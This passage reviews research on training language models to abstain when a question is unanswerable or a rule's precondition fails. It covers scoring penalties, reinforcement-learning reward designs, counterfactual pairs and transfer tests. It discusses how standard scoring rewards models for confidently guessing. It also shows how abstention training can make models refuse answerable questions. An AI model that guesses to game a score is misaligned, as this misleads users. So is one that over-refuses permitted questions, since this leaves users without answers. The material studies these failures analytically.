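| Request | Agent's query | What the rule should do |
|---|---|---|
| At least 18 | age >= 18 | Leave it alone |
| At least 18 | age > 18 | Correct it |
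| Over 18 | age > 18 | Leave it alone |

A badly written rule that replaces every > with >= passes the first two tests and fails the third. The third test serves the same purpose as the car-wash question about a gift card. But someone still has to think of that test, and an exception the author left out of the conditions will probably be missing from the tests too.

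## Training models to abstain when a rule does not apply

A model trained on many exceptions might learn to recognize others that nobody has written down. How well this works depends on what the training rewards and which cases it includes.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. A wrong answer therefore scores the same as "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth can give partial credit, but its grading instructions may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up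 claim.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence level t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Under ordinary scoring, a model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 points from answering, so it should answer. With t = 75%, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (This is Chow's rule in other units, and Terven and colleagues trained a model with an equivalent reward.)

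Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state t in the instructions. If the penalty is secret, a model that abstains often may score best under one penalty and a model that guesses often under another. If the instructions make the penalty known, a single model can do best at every level. They also want the penalty included in the prominent tests, because a separate test for hallucinations has little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing. They published a later version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

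When a model is answering, a penalty for wrong forecasts affects only whether it gives a forecast it is unsure of. If it assigns a 98% probability to the company with the generous owner spending 90 million, it will give that forecast at t = 90%, just as it would under ordinary scoring. During training, the penalty can also help the model learn what such companies have in common, because confident wrong forecasts about them lower the reward, but only if the training data include some of these companies.

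### How reinforcement learning reduced refusals

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses to its training questions, and an algorithm makes it more likely to give the kinds of response that earned more reward. For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models this way on about 40,000 competition math problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

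After the training, the models rarely refused to answer a set of unanswerable math questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models refused at most 1% of the questions. Because every training problem had a solution, the rule "there is always an answer" had no exceptions from which the models could learn when it fails.

Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini create exceptions by rewriting solvable problems so that they no longer had an answer. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. In one original problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out that the numbers start from 1. A model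 given ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. When the training included altered problems, its response identified both the starting number and the count as unknown.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 rewrites and judged 87% sound. Training on the other 13% would teach a model the wrong behavior, for instance by rewarding it for refusing a problem that still has a solution.

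The table shows the effect of replacing 10% of the training problems with altered versions. The last column is the average across five tests made up of solvable problems.

| Model | Refused unanswerable math problems, ordinary → mixed training | Accuracy on solvable problems, ordinary → mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
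| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Three of the models refused far more often than before any training but lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The smallest model began to refuse reliably only when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. A share of 1% had little effect on any of the models. A share of 50% raised refusals by Qwen2.5-7B to about 95%, but its accuracy on solvable problems fell by about 10 points compared with ordinary training.

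### Why training needs both versions of a case

The right share of exceptions depends on what a model can score without looking for them. Suppose that a developer trains a model on 1,000 companies and rewards it for correctly deciding whether the spending rule applies:

| Training cases | Always applies the rule | Never applies the rule | Checks who covers the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary, 10 exceptions | 99% | 1% | 100% |
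| 500 ordinary, 500 exceptions | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 exceptions | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If q is the share of exceptions, a model that ignores the condition can score up to the larger of q and 1 − q. Checking the condition can therefore add at most the smaller of the two, which is 1 point in the first row, 50 in the second and 0 in the third, where a model that always refuses already gets a perfect score.

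Equal numbers are not enough if the two groups also differ in some other way. If all 500 exceptions have a new owner and none of the ordinary companies does, a model could score 100% by dropping the rule whenever a text mentions a new owner. With paired cases that differ only in whether the new owner covers the losses, that shortcut scores 50%. (CliffLoss gave more weight to contrasts that the data already contained, whereas pairs add new ones.)

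Balanced pairs have a side effect, which is that they make exceptions look common. A developer can correct for this with

real odds = odds learned from balanced pairs × (real share of exceptions / real share of ordinary cases).

If a model trained on balanced pairs puts the odds of an exception at 9 to 1, but only 2% of real companies are exceptions, the corrected odds are 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1. That is a chance of about 16%, the same as for a company flagged by the checking procedure in the first example. The correction matters much less when the text almost settles whether the company is an exception, for example by quoting a contract in which the owner guarantees all the company's debts.

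The best-known use of such pairs is *counterfactually augmented data*, which Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton introduced in 2020. They paid people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. In the original reviews, words such as "horror" and "romantic" helped predict whether the reviewer liked the film. In an edited pair, the genre stays the same while the verdict changes, so those words no longer help predict it. Many classifiers trained only on the original reviews did much worse on the edited ones, while those trained on both versions did well on both.

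Later results were less encouraging. In the same year, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Edited pairs helped these models on new collections of sentences no more than an equal number of ordinary examples did. In 2022, Nitish Joshi and He He suggested that this is because editors tend to make the same few kinds of change, so a model learns to look for those and may neglect other features that matter just as much. If every pair in the spending data differs in ownership, a model may learn to check ownership and still miss a court order that freezes a company's accounts.

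Training on pairs can also have only a small advantage over simpler abstention training. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains a model to switch from answering to abstaining when the passages it receives no longer contain enough evidence. On unanswerable questions from three outside collections, the model gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a simpler method. The model did better than the simpler method on two collections and worse on the third.

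### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

Instead of rewarding a bare "I don't know" in full, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, made most of the reward for abstaining depend on a correct explanation. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and first trained it on 4,600 worked examples, about half of them unanswerable. DeepSeek-V3 had written the examples, which covered subjects from medicine to fact-checking. Reinforcement learning followed, using the math problems from Shi and colleagues in a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable. The rewards were:

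| Response | Question is answerable | Question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the gap named correctly | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without the correct gap | −1 | 0.3 |

A response in the right format earned another point in every case, which does not affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

These numbers imply a threshold. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, a the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable, and k its chance of naming the gap correctly if it is not. The expected rewards are

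answering: (1 − u) × a

abstaining: u × (0.3 + 0.7k) − (1 − u).

Abstaining is better when

u × (0.3 + 0.7k) > (1 − u) × (1 + a).

For a model that solves 80% of answerable problems, the reward favors abstaining when u is above 0.86 if the model can never name the gap (k = 0) and above 0.64 if it always can (k = 1). The reward therefore encourages a model to abstain at a lower u when it can name the gap.

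This is the earlier threshold F / (M + F), with 1 + a as the harm from a false exception and 0.3 + 0.7k as the harm from a missed one. Abstain-R1's reward differs from the scheme of Kalai and colleagues in how it treats questions that have an answer the model cannot find. Abstain-R1 is meant to detect faulty questions, and its reward still favors guessing on answerable ones. If the model knows a problem is solvable but has no idea how to solve it, a guess carries no penalty, but "I don't know" loses a point.

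In practice, the threshold was probably higher than 0.64 even for good explanations, because the small model that judged whether explanations were correct during training was strict. In a check of 174 explanations for math problems, OpenAI's stronger o4-mini accepted 153, but the small judge accepted only 59 of those (39%). If a perfect explanation earns full credit 39% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.76.

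Liang and colleagues tested the result on about 2,900 questions, mostly of the same kinds as the training examples. The table gives percentages. "With examples" means the prompt contained five solved questions, one of them unanswerable.

| Model | Correct, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Named the gap, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
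| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, with examples | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with examples | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Before training, the model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. After training, it abstained more often on unanswerable questions, by 48 percentage points, and could usually explain why it abstained. The same gap was 44 points for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model.

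Learning to abstain reduced the model's gains on answerable questions. Liang and colleagues emphasize that accuracy on these questions rose by 8.4 points from where the model started, but the same training without unanswerable questions raised it by 18.7 points, about 10 points more. Most of this difference must come from answerable questions on which the model abstained, because it was right on 72% of the ones it did answer, compared with 68% for the version that almost never abstained.

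Putting examples in the prompt achieved much of the same effect without training. The examples brought the difference in abstention rates to 36 points for the 3B model and 51 points for the 32B model, which was also much more accurate than Abstain-R1. Training therefore makes most sense for a developer who has to use a small model.

Liang and colleagues also varied the penalty for abstaining on an answerable question. Removing it would lower the threshold from 0.64 to 0.44 for a model that solves 80% of problems and always names the gap. As the lower threshold implies, the model abstained more without the penalty, on 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones. The difference between the two rates fell only from 48 points to 46. The penalty mainly affected how cautious the model was, and had little effect on how well it told the two kinds of question apart.

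Reinforcement learning alone could teach the model when to abstain, but not how to explain why reliably. A version trained without the worked examples abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but identified what was missing in only 8.5%. It seldom produced explanations good enough to earn the extra reward, so it had few successful ones to learn from.

### Rewarding an early stop

Tsvilodub and colleagues, who found that reasoning models kept writing long after they had noticed a gap, designed a reward called SURE to stop them. A judge model finds the first sentence of the reasoning that mentions missing information. If that is sentence m out of n, the reward is

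0.5 + 0.5 × A − 0.5 × (n − m)/n,

where A is 1 if the final response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is 0. Suppose a model notices a gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It earns 0.63 if it writes 40 sentences in all and 0.92 if it stops after 12. A right response always earns more than 0.5 and a wrong one never does, so stopping early cannot make up for an error.

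The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and every prompt warned that information might be missing. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7% according to the abstract, and recall rose by 17.5 percentage points according to the results section. Reasoning became 44% shorter on average, falling from 1,261 to 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and from 1,055 to 689 on answerable ones. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

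A reward for accuracy alone lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and adding a plain penalty for length lowered it by 9. SURE's clearest benefit is therefore shorter reasoning with little loss of accuracy. On questions from AbstentionBench, the accuracy reward raised the 4-billion-parameter models' recall more than SURE did. For questions with a false premise or no objective answer, recall rose from 46% to 73% with the accuracy reward and to 61% with SURE. But the accuracy reward lowered accuracy on the answerable questions in that group from 64% to 56%, while it was 66% with SURE.

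Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE, for one of the models, with the alarm that Liu and colleagues built from a probe on a model's hidden states. The probe-based system abstained on 79.2% of unanswerable questions and 33.3% of answerable ones. With SURE, the rates were 83.4% and 18.4%, which is better on both.

However, SURE could discourage models from noting missing information, which is a useful habit. Suppose a model states in sentence 5 that the problem doesn't give a certain number, then works that number out from the other facts and solves the problem correctly in 50 sentences. It scores only 0.55, but would have scored 1 without that statement. The judge ignores a plan to check for gaps, but a careful model will sometimes report a gap that it can later fill.

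### Adjusting the reward to the difficulty

All these methods need questions that somebody has marked as unanswerable. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use only questions with known answers and treat the ones a model keeps getting wrong as the ones on which it should abstain. They build on TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The model responds to each question eight times, and the share of correct answers among its attempts is

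p = correct / (correct + wrong).

The training algorithm converts rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better each response did than the average for the same question. TIAR then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the fraction of non-abstaining responses that are correct. If one response is correct, five are wrong and two abstain, p is 1/6 and each abstention's advantage rises from about 0.7 to about 1.4. If five are correct, one is wrong and two abstain, p is 5/6 and it falls from about −0.7 to about −1.4.

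Accuracy fell by 0.8 points when Pan and colleagues instead changed the reward for abstaining before calculating the advantages. That change raises the average reward on hard questions, which reduces the advantage of the rare correct answers.

TIAR strengthens the training signal but does not change when abstaining is the better choice. Under TruthRL's rewards, an attempt with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is better when p is below 50%. If abstaining earns 1 − 2p instead, it is still better only when p is below 50%, but its advantage doubles.

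The results are consistent with such a modest change. Pan and colleagues report that TIAR had the best F1 score in five of AbstentionBench's six categories, but this counts ties and categories where only one of the two models they trained had the best score. On either model alone, TIAR was best or tied for best in no more than three categories. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 data sets, about as many as expected by chance. Averaged over the six data sets the researchers use to represent the categories, F1 rose by 0.4 points for Llama and fell by 0.7 for Qwen3-8B, while accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.9 points, respectively. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

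The idea could still help with exceptions, because p depends on whether the answers are right, not on whether the model is sure. If a model confidently forecasts 90 million for a company that spent 400 million, p is 0, and any abstention earns the largest possible bonus. But if all eight responses give the same wrong forecast, there is no abstention to reinforce.

### From missing numbers to changed mechanisms

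Training on problems with missing numbers would be far more useful if it also taught models to notice other failed preconditions. Shi and colleagues found evidence of such transfer. After training on altered math problems, Qwen2.5-7B refused to answer 94% of the unanswerable factual questions in the SelfAware collection, such as where all the aliens are, compared with 1% after ordinary training. The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge.

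That conclusion goes too far, because they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions. A model that had learned to refuse every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%. Testing on SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions would have shown whether this happened. High scores on the unanswerable questions are also easy to get. The small model behind Abstain-R1 refused 82.3% of them before any abstention training, although it abstained on only 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in the researchers' own test.

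Abstain-R1's results on a second outside collection, Abstain-QA, are more informative because they cover both kinds of question. The table shows how often the model abstained before and after training:

| Subject | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about people and things, many of them obscure | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% |
| Carnatic (South Indian classical) music | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% |
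| School and university subjects | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |

Training clearly helped with the general facts. On music, the model became more cautious about everything but only slightly more selective, and on academic subjects it hardly changed. These results also don't fully test the model on new kinds of exception, because the worked examples at the start of training included questions about world knowledge.

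*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about time, some of which resemble cases where a rule's precondition has lapsed. When asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but her marriage had ended in 1965, so the question had no answer. Reinforcement learning made a model with only 1.5 billion parameters more accurate than GPT-4o on such questions. It was also better at abstaining than the same model trained only on worked examples, but this ability carried over poorly to questions on other subjects.

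Part of the performance lost on new questions may be easy to recover. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a small trained add-on that chooses between two answers and "cannot answer". On new question sets, its score for "cannot answer" still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. Its performance fell because its answers were worse and the fixed cutoff it had learned for abstaining no longer suited the questions. A developer can reset the cutoff for a new setting without retraining the model.

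Learning to abstain when a number is missing may not transfer to cases where a mechanism has changed, because the two problems are detected differently. If a number is missing, the calculation stops or continues only because the model invents a value. Checking that every quantity has a value will find most such gaps. In the example of the company that was taken over, no number is missing and the calculation can be completed. To detect the problem, a model has to identify why spending used to follow revenue and check whether that reason still holds.

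The right response may be different too, since a model that knows the owner's budget can still make a forecast. Rewarding only "I don't know" on exceptions would teach the model to withhold forecasts it could have made.

None of these studies trained a model on some kinds of changed mechanism and tested it on others. Shi and colleagues trained on all five of their kinds of edit together, but they could have run a similar test by leaving one out of training. For the spending rule, a developer could write pairs about owners who cover losses, courts that freeze accounts, and mergers halfway through the year, then train on two of these kinds and test on the third. The test would need both versions of each pair to show whether the model had become more selective or only more cautious. It would also have to count a forecast from the right alternative rule as correct.
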